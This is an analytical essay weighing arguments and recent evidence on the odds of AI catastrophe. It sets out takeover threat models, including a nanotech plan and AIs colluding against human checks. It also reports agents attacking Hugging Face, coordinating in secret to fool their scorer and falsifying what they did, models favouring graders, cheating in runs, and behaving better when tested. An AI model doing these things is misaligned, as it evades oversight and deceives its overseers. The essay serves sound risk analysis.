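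Yudkowsky answers this kind of objection by arguing that the number of goals makes no difference. A superintelligence that wanted a million staples and as many paperclips as possible would quickly make the staples, then turn everything else into paperclips. A hundred more goals wouldn't help us, because once it had satisfied most of them, it would use the remaining resources for whichever goals could still use more.

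That works for staples, but the outcome could be very different if one of the hundred goals is for people to live well. "Most possible aims" includes every aim that could exist, while training on human writing makes some aims far more likely than others. The pessimists need their claim to be true of the aims that training is likely to produce, and they can't show that by counting possible aims.

Soares argues that humanlike thinking may not be enough for a good outcome, because the same habits of thought can lead to different conclusions in a mind with different motives. Suppose developers trained an AI to think exactly like the mathematician John von Neumann. It might reason, as he would in its place, that it was clearly not human and that alien beings were trying to use it. It might then decide to work out what it really wanted before helping them.

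Amodei accepts a more moderate argument for danger, which is that AI systems develop many kinds of strange behaviour, some of it will be persistent and coherent, and some of that will be destructive. A model might learn to rebel from science fiction, decide that humans deserve extermination for how they treat animals, or conclude that it is playing a video game in which the goal is to defeat everyone else. He therefore calls misalignment a real risk, but denies that it is "inevitable, or even probable, from first principles". He says the odds are good if people act decisively and carefully.

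Greenblatt thinks a superintelligence's slight concern for people might prevent extinction, but this would not be enough for a good outcome. Its aims would also have to leave room for human control.

### Winning a conflict

In Yudkowsky's standard example, an AI gets access to the internet, emails DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order, and persuades or bribes someone to mix the proteins. The mixture forms a microscopic factory, which builds machines that spread through the atmosphere and kill everyone at the same moment. He offers this as a lower bound on what such an AI could do, since something much smarter than us would presumably find a better plan.

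The argument doesn't depend much on the microscopic machines, which some readers may find far-fetched. Amodei compares advanced AI to a country of 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel laureate, who think ten times as fast as everyone else. He says such a country would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it tried. The AIs would have no bodies, but they could control existing robots, design new ones and pay humans to do things. Christiano agrees that humanity would have very little chance of keeping meaningful control if someone were running extremely powerful unaligned systems.

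Christiano disputes that such a system would face a world like ours. Before any AI can build microscopic weapons, slightly weaker ones will either have killed people in more ordinary ways or have greatly advanced human science. He doubts that AI systems could hide their abilities while they waited, because developers train them to do impressive things and gradient descent weeds out systems that don't. He also thinks the most powerful system would probably have many near-equals, some of which might be on our side.

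Yudkowsky expects that twenty superintelligences with different aims would make a deal among themselves and leave humanity out of it. One that was checking another's designs for traps could agree to keep quiet in exchange for a share of the universe. Christiano replies that using AI systems to check each other doesn't rely on their wanting to help, because developers can train them to raise convincing objections to each other's proposals and keep searching until they find a system that does. Amodei is less confident that AI systems would keep each other in check. Companies use similar training methods and may build on a small number of base models, so the defenders could have the same flaw as the attacker.

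The step is very hard to deny if one system is far ahead of everything else, but it could be false if many systems advanced together and enough of them stayed trustworthy.

### One critical try

Yudkowsky says that most of the danger comes from having to succeed on the "first critical try", the first time anyone runs a system capable enough to kill everybody if its aims are wrong. That system might be one that developers have asked to build microscopic machines, one that can get online without permission and pay someone to build them, or one that can hack enough computers to create something smarter than itself. Developers who got the aims wrong would not be alive to correct them.

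Suppose each design has a 10% chance of working and engineers learn nothing from their failures. Their chance of at least one success is 10% with one attempt and about 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰) with 20. Real engineers do learn from their failures, so being able to retry raises their chances by even more than this.

Christiano accepts that there is only one critical try, but accuses Yudkowsky of wrongly inferring from this that we can't learn anything useful beforehand. Researchers can experiment on small models of alignment failures, and they can set standards for interpretability and work towards meeting them. The accusation is slightly unfair, because *AGI Ruin* says plainly that weaker systems can provide many kinds of information. Its pessimism comes from later items on its list, which give reasons to think that the information won't carry over to stronger systems.

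One reason is that a system might deliberately behave well to fool its developers. Yudkowsky guesses that about half of the alignment problems of superintelligence will first appear after systems have begun to deceive us in this way. Some problems may not appear until it is too late. For example, a system can't seriously consider a real opportunity to defeat its creators before it has one, and a staged opportunity in a laboratory may not have the same effect.

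Christiano replies that researchers can study deception in advance. He argues that they will fail regardless of the other problems if they can't solve it, but that solving it would let them trust what they see and study the rest, so the problems hidden by deception add little to the overall difficulty. This is a good reply if researchers can tell when they have succeeded. But a partial solution that left only the subtlest deception would look just like a complete one, and Amodei reports that one of Anthropic's models could already recognise some of its safety tests.

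Soares adds a historical argument. Newton's mechanics passed test after test but turned out to be wrong at very high energies. Humanity's first theory of how AI systems think will be based on weaker systems, and it will have to be right about the first system with a real chance of overthrowing us. Yet Newton's mechanics was accurate enough to send people to the Moon. A first theory of AI doesn't have to be exactly right, and whether it is close enough depends on how much the more powerful systems differ from the ones researchers have tested.

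Christiano expects that by the time AI can double the pace of AI research, it will also be able to greatly speed up work on alignment. Soares expects researchers to understand networks well enough to make them much more capable long before they understand them well enough to align them. Yudkowsky adds that people wouldn't be able to check a superintelligence's proposals. Christiano answers that checking work is much easier than producing it in almost every field. That is true of most research and engineering, but alignment work may be harder to check, since a bad proposal could look fine until the critical try.

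The step would be false if the first serious failures were disasters that humanity could survive and learn from. Gradual progress makes this more likely, because the first systems to turn on people might not be strong enough to win.

### Competition

Having only one critical try would be less frightening if a developer could spend 50 years on it. But *AGI Ruin* assumes that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. If the leader holds back, that only delays the danger, unless hardware and software progress both stop worldwide.

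So building a safe AI isn't enough, because someone also has to use it to stop others from building an unsafe one. Yudkowsky calls this a "pivotal act". His example is destroying all GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He doesn't recommend this, but uses it to show roughly how powerful the AI would have to be. He argues that any AI powerful enough for such a task is dangerous, so a harmless one couldn't stop the others.

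Competition can make failure nearly certain even when the problem is only moderately hard. Suppose six developers each have an 80% chance of aligning their AI, their results are independent, and one failure kills everyone. The chance that all six succeed is 0.8⁶, or 26%, so a person could think that any given company will probably succeed and still expect everyone to die. If each developer has a 50% chance, the chance that all six succeed falls to 1.6%.

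Christiano, however, thinks one developer's success would help protect people from the others' failures, even without a pivotal act. He thinks aligned AI systems could advance alignment research, demonstrate the danger convincingly and take up the opportunities a misaligned system would need to grow. If the first success protected everyone, the chance of survival in the example would return to about 80%. It would also be about 80% if all six developers used the same methods and so succeeded or failed together. The shared flaws that Amodei fears would make AI systems worse at policing each other, but would also mean fewer separate chances for something to go wrong.

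Christiano also thinks Yudkowsky dismisses government action too easily. Strict limits on powerful computers would be an unusual political success, but Christiano gives them much better odds than Yudkowsky gives survival. He warns that if an AI company had the power to impose such limits by itself, states would see that company as a threat to their existence.

Amodei was closer to the pessimists on competition. In January 2026 he called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", because other companies and authoritarian countries would continue. He hoped to gain a few years by denying those countries advanced chips. Byrnes argues that competition leaves a risk of takeover even if AI is technically easy to control, since someone still has to choose to control it.

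The strong form of this step is a claim about politics, so no discovery about neural networks could establish it. Governments would make it false by agreeing to a treaty and enforcing it, and Yudkowsky and Soares now campaign for one.

### Hard in principle or hard in practice

Yudkowsky thinks ordinary science could solve alignment if it had a century and unlimited retries, though people sometimes take pessimists like him to believe that nobody could ever align a superintelligence. He says that if we received a textbook from a hundred years in the future, containing the simple ideas that work, we could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He compares the missing ideas to a change in how researchers build neural networks. For decades most networks used a complicated function called the sigmoid, which made networks with many layers hard to train. A much simpler function,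 which replaces negative numbers with zero, works far better, but the field took decades to find and adopt it.

His near-zero odds are therefore a prediction about what particular people will achieve in limited time. He thinks most safety researchers choose problems on which they can appear to succeed, and that the field can't recognise real progress. Young scientists often start on a hard problem full of optimism and become cynical after they fail to solve it. In this case the first failure would leave no one alive to warn others. He also says that a world likely to survive would have had a written plan decades ago, and ours has none.

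Christiano agrees with parts of Yudkowsky's case. He thinks many alignment projects make no progress on the key difficulties, and that governments could easily respond to a clear danger in a totally unproductive way. He also thinks nothing will force companies to solve alignment in time, because they can build valuable products without solving it. But he doubts that successful efforts usually have the kind of plan Yudkowsky is looking for, and he thinks humanity has worked so little on alignment that we mostly don't know how hard it is.

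That uncertainty is an argument against near-zero odds, because if the problem is easy, it might be solved even if people handle it badly. *Success without dignity*, titled in response to Yudkowsky's essay *Death with Dignity*, suggests that roughly human-level AI may be easy to align, though it could also be extremely hard. If it is easy, aligned systems could greatly outnumber misaligned ones and help with the challenges that follow.

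Suppose someone gives a 30% chance to the problem being easy. They expect a good outcome 80% of the time if it is easy, and 2% of the time if it is hard:

0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 2% = 25.4%

To get the total chance of a good outcome below 5%, a pessimist would have to put the chance that the problem is easy below 4%. So besides showing that the developers are careless, the pessimist needs to be about 96% sure that careless developers can't succeed.

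### What near-zero odds require

The table sets out how much stronger each step has to be to justify near-zero odds, assuming that someone builds superintelligence.

| Step | Enough for a substantial risk | Needed for odds near zero |
|---|---|---|
| Training | It sometimes produces the wrong aims | No method available in time reliably produces the right ones |
| Greater capability | Aims may diverge from what developers wanted | They almost always diverge, and developers can't correct them |
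| Room for humans | Some likely aims favour taking control | Nearly all likely aims do |
| Conflict | A misaligned system might win | One almost certainly wins in the end |
| One critical try | Some failures are permanent | Earlier experiments also teach too little to prevent one |
| Competition | Hurry causes mistakes | Nobody gains enough time, and no success protects against later failures |

The odds are near zero only if every entry in the right-hand column is true. If even one has a fair chance of being false, and people can take advantage of that, a good outcome has a fair chance too. But the entries are not independent. A sudden jump in capability would make several of them true together, because developers would have less time to correct a system's aims, fewer comparable systems to defend them and less relevant experience. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*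 therefore treats the speed of AI progress as one of the main sources of the dispute. Another is whether methods like today's can produce aligned systems at all.

Christiano accepts most of the middle column. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, while Yudkowsky's p(doom) is above 95%. If these estimates referred to the same outcome, moving from the first to the second would take at least six bits of evidence. *AGI Ruin* supplies little new evidence. As Christiano complains, it mostly reasons from general principles or draws controversial conclusions from facts that nobody disputes.

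## What does the behaviour of current AI systems say about the odds?

How far a finding should move an estimate depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the finding if one view is right divided by its probability if the other is right. Multiplying the prior odds (the odds before the finding) by this ratio gives the new odds.

The pessimist thinks that if someone builds superintelligence, developers can't learn to align it in time, so catastrophe follows. The optimist thinks alignment is manageable and catastrophe doesn't follow. Suppose a finding is three times as likely if the optimist is right as if the pessimist is. Someone who gives catastrophe a 95% chance starts with odds of 19 to 1, and the finding cuts these to 19 to 3, or about 86%. Someone who starts at 50% has odds of 1 to 1, which fall to 1 to 3, or 25%. The evidence is equally strong for both, about 1.6 bits,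 but the first person needs nearly three such findings to reach an even chance.

Most people's beliefs are less clear-cut. Suppose someone is 90% sure that alignment is unmanageable, and puts the chance of catastrophe at 50% even if it is manageable, because developers may be careless. Their total probability of catastrophe is also 95%. The same finding lowers the 90% to 75% and the total to 87.5%. Even if they became certain that alignment was manageable, the total would fall only to 50%.

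### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, during a test of how well OpenAI's agents could hack, about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent evaluator. Two METR members worked at OpenAI for six days with Greenblatt of Redwood Research.

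OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. Many of the agents that broke the rules had accidentally been given impossible tasks. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, many of them about how to fool the program that scored their work. The attack grew out of this effort and seems to have been aimed mainly at learning how the scorer worked. Agents joined in despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained small falsifications of what the agent had done.

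METR warns that its data missed some of the activity. It also says the investigators had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

The incident looks like what pessimists predicted. The agents pursued a high score instead of what OpenAI wanted, and they cooperated with each other against the people overseeing them. But Christiano and others who expect gradual progress also expect failures like this one, in systems too weak to do irreparable harm. And with tens of thousands of agents running, even rare behaviour is likely to appear somewhere. A reasonable guess is that an incident this serious by 2026 had a 60% chance if the pessimist is right and a 30% chance if the optimist is, a ratio of 2 to 1.

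In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the attack "a major warning shot". But the surprise isn't by itself evidence for or against the view that the odds of a good outcome are close to zero. If the attack had a 1% chance of happening whether or not that view is right, it would not change the odds.

The ratio could change as people learn more about the cause. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to ask whether particular training runs reinforced such misbehaviour and whether developers' planned fixes would reliably address the causes. If both are true, the incident is much less discouraging.

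### Models that side with the grader

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader (usually another program) scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever scored well. A model trained this way may learn to aim for high scores instead of what its developers want, and its ordinary behaviour usually won't show which goal it has.

To tell the two apart, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) changed what a model believed about its grader. The researchers trained two copies of the model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, these preferences were swapped. The researchers then gave both copies a task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The more the copies' behaviour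 differed, the more the model was following the grader.

The researchers tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The figures for an earlier version were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. As training progressed, the model also sided more often with the grader over users and developers across 14 coding tests. Its choices between authorities other than the grader changed comparatively little.

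Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that seeks a grader's approval has no reason to behave as intended when no grader is present, and that if the grader is flawed, the model will do what looks right to the grader, even when it isn't. Pessimists expected training to produce aims like this.

The result is limited evidence for two reasons. These versions had none of the safety training that companies give models before releasing them. The effect may also not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it in Olmo 3, an open model, but it did not appear. This suggests that this kind of training doesn't always produce reward-seeking, though it doesn't refute the finding for o3.

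Reward-seeking may not fully explain the Hugging Face attack either. Bronson Schoen, a co-author of the o3 study, thinks the most important thing to understand about the incident is why some agents did not act like simple reward-seekers. These agents risked their own scores for the group, which an agent that cared only about its own score would not have done.

Researchers from four organisations have begun to work out why traits like reward-seeking spread. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. *Physics of RL* sets out the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

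A simplified example shows how that could happen. Suppose a model attempts 1,000 tasks in training, 10 of each of 100 kinds, and each success with a strategy multiplies the odds that it will use that strategy again by 1.01. A trick that works on only one kind of task gets 10 boosts, so its odds rise by about 10%. Working out what the grader will reward helps with every task, so it gets 1,000 boosts, and its odds rise about 21,000-fold. So a strategy that is very rare at the start can come to dominate. *Physics of RL* finds a similar pattern in a toy model, where sufficiently varied training can make up for reward-seeking being rare at first.

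This work hardly changes the odds by itself. It gives a reason to expect more reward-seeking as companies train on more kinds of task, which is bad news. But developers might also learn from it which pressures to remove, and an optimist would expect that kind of progress. The o3 result seems 60% likely on the pessimist's view and 40% likely on the optimist's, a ratio of 1.5 to 1.

### Repairing failures and judging research

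The most encouraging recent result comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They set AI agents to work on ten failures that existing tests can measure, such as deception, flattery and inventing facts. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, proposing ways to retrain a small model, trying them and building on whatever scored best. The agents could not see the test questions or copy a stronger model's behaviour, and a method failed if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

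The agents reduced all ten failures. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not been told about, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers each spent up to eight hours developing ideas, which covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

The contest was not quite fair, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so Chen and colleagues do not treat it as a direct comparison. They also caught agents cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs and excluded those runs.

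A pessimist can accept all of this, because *AGI Ruin* warns about failures that nobody can measure until it is too late, and never claimed that developers couldn't fix the ones they can measure. The result therefore favours the optimist only modestly. It was perhaps 90% likely if the optimist is right and 60% likely if the pessimist is, a ratio of 1.5 to 1.

Yudkowsky warned that training away the warning signs would partly teach a system to hide them. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) may have found a way round this in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*. When a monitor catches a model cheating in training, their method confines what the model learns from that cheating to a separate set of adjustable numbers, which they delete afterwards. This prevented even some kinds of cheating that the monitor couldn't detect, though only in small models with simple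 monitors.

Other evidence concerns whether good behaviour spreads. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) confirmed in one open model an earlier OpenAI finding that rewarding traits such as truthfulness also improves behaviour in areas the training did not cover. The effect was much weaker in the other models they tried. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their training data was not good enough for those models, and that newer models had less room to improve.

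Many safety problems have no test that shows an agent whether it has succeeded, so someone has to judge which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested AI models on choosing the better proposal in 92 pairs of safety research proposals. The best model agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher. Almost all the models were statistically hard to distinguish from coin-flipping. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, even though they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

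With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the test can't reliably rank the models. The gap with humans may also close. The best model reached 69% on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different research questions, and Baig and colleagues think future models could catch up with people.

The human scores in *TASTE* are also worrying. The researchers' estimated agreement was 53% before they discussed the proposals. It reached 77% only after discussion, and after Baig and colleagues had kept just the pairs with confident ratings and a clear gap in score. This supports Yudkowsky's complaint that the field has trouble recognising real progress.

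Automating research could make matters worse if people and AI systems both misjudge it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that even agents that aren't trying to sabotage the work could produce convincing results containing errors that neither they nor humans notice. Developers would then be confident that a misaligned system was aligned. A score as low as the one in *TASTE* was perhaps 75% likely on the pessimist's view and still 60% likely on the optimist's, since an optimist can expect models to learn to judge research later.

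### Models that recognise tests

Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of the right aims if the model can detect that it is being tested. Suppose a model with the right aims passes a safety test 95% of the time and one with the wrong aims passes 50% of the time. A pass is then 1.9 times as likely from the model with the right aims. If the model with the wrong aims can detect the test and adjust its behaviour to pass 90% of the time, that ratio falls to 1.06, and a pass provides almost no evidence about which aims a model has.

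Anthropic's newest models appear increasingly to behave better when told they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat, and it cheated 34% of the time. With one added line explaining that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, it cheated 7% of the time. The same line had little effect on the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated 57% of the time without it and 53% with it. These results are tentative and come from a couple of days' work.

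Anthropic's own audits support the same conclusion. The company examined the internal workings of Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, and judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. OpenAI similarly warns in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures in its tests does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

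### Combining the evidence

The table collects the rough guesses for the four main findings. Readers who disagree with them can substitute their own.

| Finding | Probability if the pessimist is right | Probability if the optimist is right | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack | 60% | 30% | 2 to 1 for the pessimist |
| o3 sides increasingly with the grader | 60% | 40% | 1.5 to 1 for the pessimist |
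| Agents reduce ten measurable failures | 60% | 90% | 1.5 to 1 for the optimist |
| Models judge safety research poorly | 75% | 60% | 1.25 to 1 for the pessimist |

If the findings were independent, the combined ratio would be 2 × 1.5 × 1.25 / 1.5, or 2.5 to 1 in the pessimist's favour. That would raise a 50% estimate of catastrophe to 71%, and a 5% estimate to about 12%. But the first two findings overlap, since both involve OpenAI models putting their scores ahead of their developers' wishes. If those two count as a single finding with a ratio of 2 to 1, all the findings together raise the 50% estimate to only about 63%.

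Even the larger figure is only 1.3 bits of evidence, and getting from Christiano's 22% to Yudkowsky's 95% takes about six. So someone near 95% today must be relying mostly on general arguments about AI rather than on how current systems behave.

### Does good behaviour carry over to stronger systems?

Pessimists say that good behaviour in AI systems weaker than us is little evidence of how stronger ones will behave, because a system that can't win a conflict with us has good reason to cooperate whatever its aims. Optimists object that this makes the pessimists' view very hard to test before the one critical attempt to build a stronger system safely.

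The objection limits how much pessimists can claim when current systems misbehave, though it doesn't show that the view is false. Suppose an optimist gives weak systems a 95% chance of behaving well and a pessimist gives them 90%. The pessimist can dismiss good behaviour, which favours the optimist by only 1.06 to 1, but bad behaviour then favours the pessimist by only 2 to 1 (10% against 5%). If the pessimist had instead given good behaviour a 50% chance, bad behaviour would favour the pessimist by 10 to 1, but good behaviour would be real evidence for the optimist, at 1.9 to 1. So nobody can consistently dismiss every well-behaved model and also treat the Hugging Face attack as near-proof.

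Current models allow a partial test of whether behaviour changes suddenly as systems improve. The retraining methods that Chen and colleagues' agents found kept working on larger models, which is mildly reassuring, although those models were still far less capable than people. Fable 5.2 is less reassuring, because being told about a test made little difference to how one version behaved and a large difference to the next, a small example of the abrupt change that pessimists fear. But an outsider noticed the change within days of the model's release, and nobody had been harmed.

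It would help if each side said in advance what it would accept as evidence against its view. In *AGI Ruin*, the signs that a world will survive are mostly about people. Such a world has a written plan and a field that can tell real progress from apparent progress. By that standard, a well-behaved model is much weaker evidence of a good outcome than a plan that survives expert criticism.

One part of the dispute is how suddenly AI will improve, and Christiano has named a result that would make him more pessimistic about it. In 2021 he gave AI at most an 8% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. Christiano wrote in 2022 that a win might raise his probability of a very rapid takeoff in AI capabilities from 30% to 50%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. The two forecasts imply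 a likelihood ratio of at least 2 to 1 in Yudkowsky's favour, which would raise Christiano's 30% to at least 46%, close to the 50% he had named.

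## Does breaking the question into steps give a better estimate?

General arguments about AI don't come with numbers attached. One way to get a number out of them is to split the argument into steps, estimate each step and multiply. Each figure after the first has to assume that all the earlier steps have happened:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B if A) × P(C if A and B)

The formula is always true. The dispute is over whether people can supply good numbers for it.

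### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith made the best-known estimate of this kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), while working at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research. The estimate concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science or persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they could do with power over people. He calls these APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware).

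| Premise, for the period to 2070 | Probability if the earlier premises are true | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
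| 4. Some systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5% and said he would probably add a percentage point or two for catastrophes from power-seeking AI that don't fit all six premises. The estimate leaves out misuse by humans. When he tried low and high values for each premise, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate also moved between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood.

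In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the total to more than 10%, but he did not publish new figures for the premises in the report. Greater confidence in the first two would be almost enough to explain the change. If both are certain and the other four figures stay the same, the total is 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95, or 9.9%. A reader in 2026 might well treat those two as nearly settled. But the other figures shouldn't stay the same. Carlsmith put premise 3 at 40% partly because 50 years is a long time to make progress, and researchers will have less time if APS systems arrive decades before 2070. Raising premise 3 to 60% as well would bring the total to about 15%.

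Open Philanthropy also invited outside reviews, and twelve reviewers let Carlsmith publish their figures in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021). Their totals ranged from the philosopher David Thorstad's 0.00002% to Soares's figure of more than 77%. Six gave 2% or less, and five gave more than Carlsmith's 5%. Thorstad's total is so low because he gave premise 3 a 0.1% chance and premise 5 a 0.5% chance. If he had given both premises Carlsmith's 40%, his total would have been 0.7%.

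### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky thinks nobody should make estimates this way. His main example in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* comes from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him about a 50% chance at each, or roughly a 2% chance of passing all six. By the following March, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

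Yudkowsky blames three mistakes. First, people don't fully condition the probability of each step on the earlier steps having happened. A candidate who has won four stages is probably much stronger than Silver had thought, and it is hard to adjust far enough for a surprise that hasn't happened yet. Second, people treat a step as necessary when the outcome could happen without it. Third, they avoid probabilities close to 0% or 100%, so every extra step lowers the product, which tempts sceptics to add more steps. *Multiple stage fallacy* points out that Silver may still have been right to give Trump a low chance at the start.

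Yudkowsky also attacked the programmer Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) works. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that he had made every step conditional on the earlier ones and knew of no serious alternative route. He added that people often predict the share of visitors who will become customers by multiplying the shares who pass each stage, and that this works much better than guessing the total. But he conceded that it is very hard to imagine having fully absorbed several surprises in a row. The customer example also doesn't help Carlsmith much, because a business can count how many people pass each stage, and nobody can do that for the six premises.

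The reviews allow a rough test of whether multiplying pushes estimates down:

- Ben Garfinkel's six figures multiply to 0.4%. He wrote in the comments on *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that he would have predicted something closer to a couple of percent, and Carlsmith agreed that the number of steps might have biased the result downwards.
- Daniel Kokotajlo's figures multiply to 44%, but he gave 65% overall, partly because of the multiple-stage fallacy.
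- The forecasting company Good Judgment put the same questions to 21 superforecasters. Their median figures multiply to 0.2%, but their median for the whole argument was 1%. (Medians don't have to multiply neatly, so this may explain some of the gap.)

All three gaps are in the direction Yudkowsky predicts. They show that people's answers are inconsistent, but not which answer is better. A vivid story can also make people overestimate the probability of the overall outcome, as the mention of loss of control seems to have done in the AI Impacts survey. Carlsmith makes the related point that stating an argument in very few premises can hide how many things must be true for it to hold.

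### When survival needs many steps

Soares objected to Carlsmith's framing as well as the arithmetic. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* he called 5% "much too low". He later argued in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022) that catastrophe happens by default and that survival is the outcome that needs many things to go right. He put the chance of catastrophe from misalignment in our lifetimes above 90%.

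His conditions for survival fall into three groups. First, the world has to be in a state where a leading developer can use AGI to prevent disaster and has enough time to prepare. Second, researchers have to notice every lethal technical problem early enough to solve it. Third, the developer's staff have to tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure and avoid leaking the technology to less careful rivals.

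Whether catastrophe or survival requires every condition to hold can affect the estimate more than the probability assigned to any one condition. Suppose there are six independent conditions, each with a 50% chance. The probability of catastrophe is 1.6% if catastrophe requires all six, but 98.4% if survival does.

Soares admits that not all of his conditions are strictly necessary, since a good enough technical solution might make up for poor coordination. Treating them all as necessary is one of the mistakes Yudkowsky warns about, and here it makes survival look too unlikely. A commenter also complained that Soares assumes an early misaligned AI would defeat humanity. Carlsmith's premise 5 largely overlaps with this assumption, and he gave it a probability of only 40%.

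Soares also accepts that the conditions are correlated, because a civilisation competent enough to meet one would probably meet the others. He gives no figures for this, but invented ones show the effect. Suppose there is a 10% chance that humanity handles AI competently, in which case each of the three groups of conditions has a 90% chance of being met. Otherwise each has a 20% chance. The chance of survival is then:

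0.1 × 0.9³ + 0.9 × 0.2³ = 8.0%

Each group has a 27% chance overall, so treating them as independent would give a survival chance of 0.27³, or 2.0%. Allowing for the correlation makes survival four times as likely, and about nine tenths of that chance comes from the competent case. If the chance of competence were 30% instead, survival would rise to 22%. The long list of conditions therefore matters less than it seems to. Soares agrees, saying that the one thing he already knows of that could overturn his whole argument is humanity rapidly becoming much more competent about AGI than it seems to be about everything else. He doubts this will happen, and cites the US government's early response to COVID, which included a ban on private testing.

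### Survival stories

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the ways humanity could survive. They describe four:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying us.
- **Oversight:** people reliably detect and disable any system that wants to destroy us.

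Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, so its chance of destruction is the product of the four chances of failure. As before, each figure assumes that the earlier stories have failed. Cappelen and colleagues work through several imaginary people:

| Chance that each story succeeds | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
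| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 66% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 48% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 22% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6% |
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |

They also calculate that someone who gives each story a 5% to 25% chance should put the chance of destruction between 24% and 81%. The lower figure should be about 32% (0.75⁴).

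Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is at least 5%, because each story faces serious challenges and only someone very confident in them could put the risk lower. Someone who gives the two plateaus an 80% chance between them still needs a 75% chance that alignment or oversight works to get the risk down to 5%. But the question covers thousands of years, which makes lasting success much harder. If oversight had a 0.1% chance of failing each year, the chance of failure would be 7% by 2100 and 63% within 1,000 years. Their definition of destruction is also narrower than disempowerment, since it excludes cases where AI systems take political control but leave people free in their personal lives. The results are therefore not directly comparable with Carlsmith's.

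Although the method starts from survival, its arithmetic is the same as Carlsmith's and the opposite of Soares's. Catastrophe requires every survival story to fail, so adding stories lowers the estimated risk. The philosopher Leonard Dung objected that the list may be incomplete, in which case the method gives only an upper bound on the risk. In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues agreed in principle and accepted a fifth story, in which aligned AI systems restrain misaligned ones. If the moderate optimist gives this story a 50% chance too, the estimated risk falls from 6% to 3%. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that other missing stories would change the estimate much. They argue that if you have thought of all the usual reasons why a friend might skip your party, the friend probably won't stay away for some other reason.

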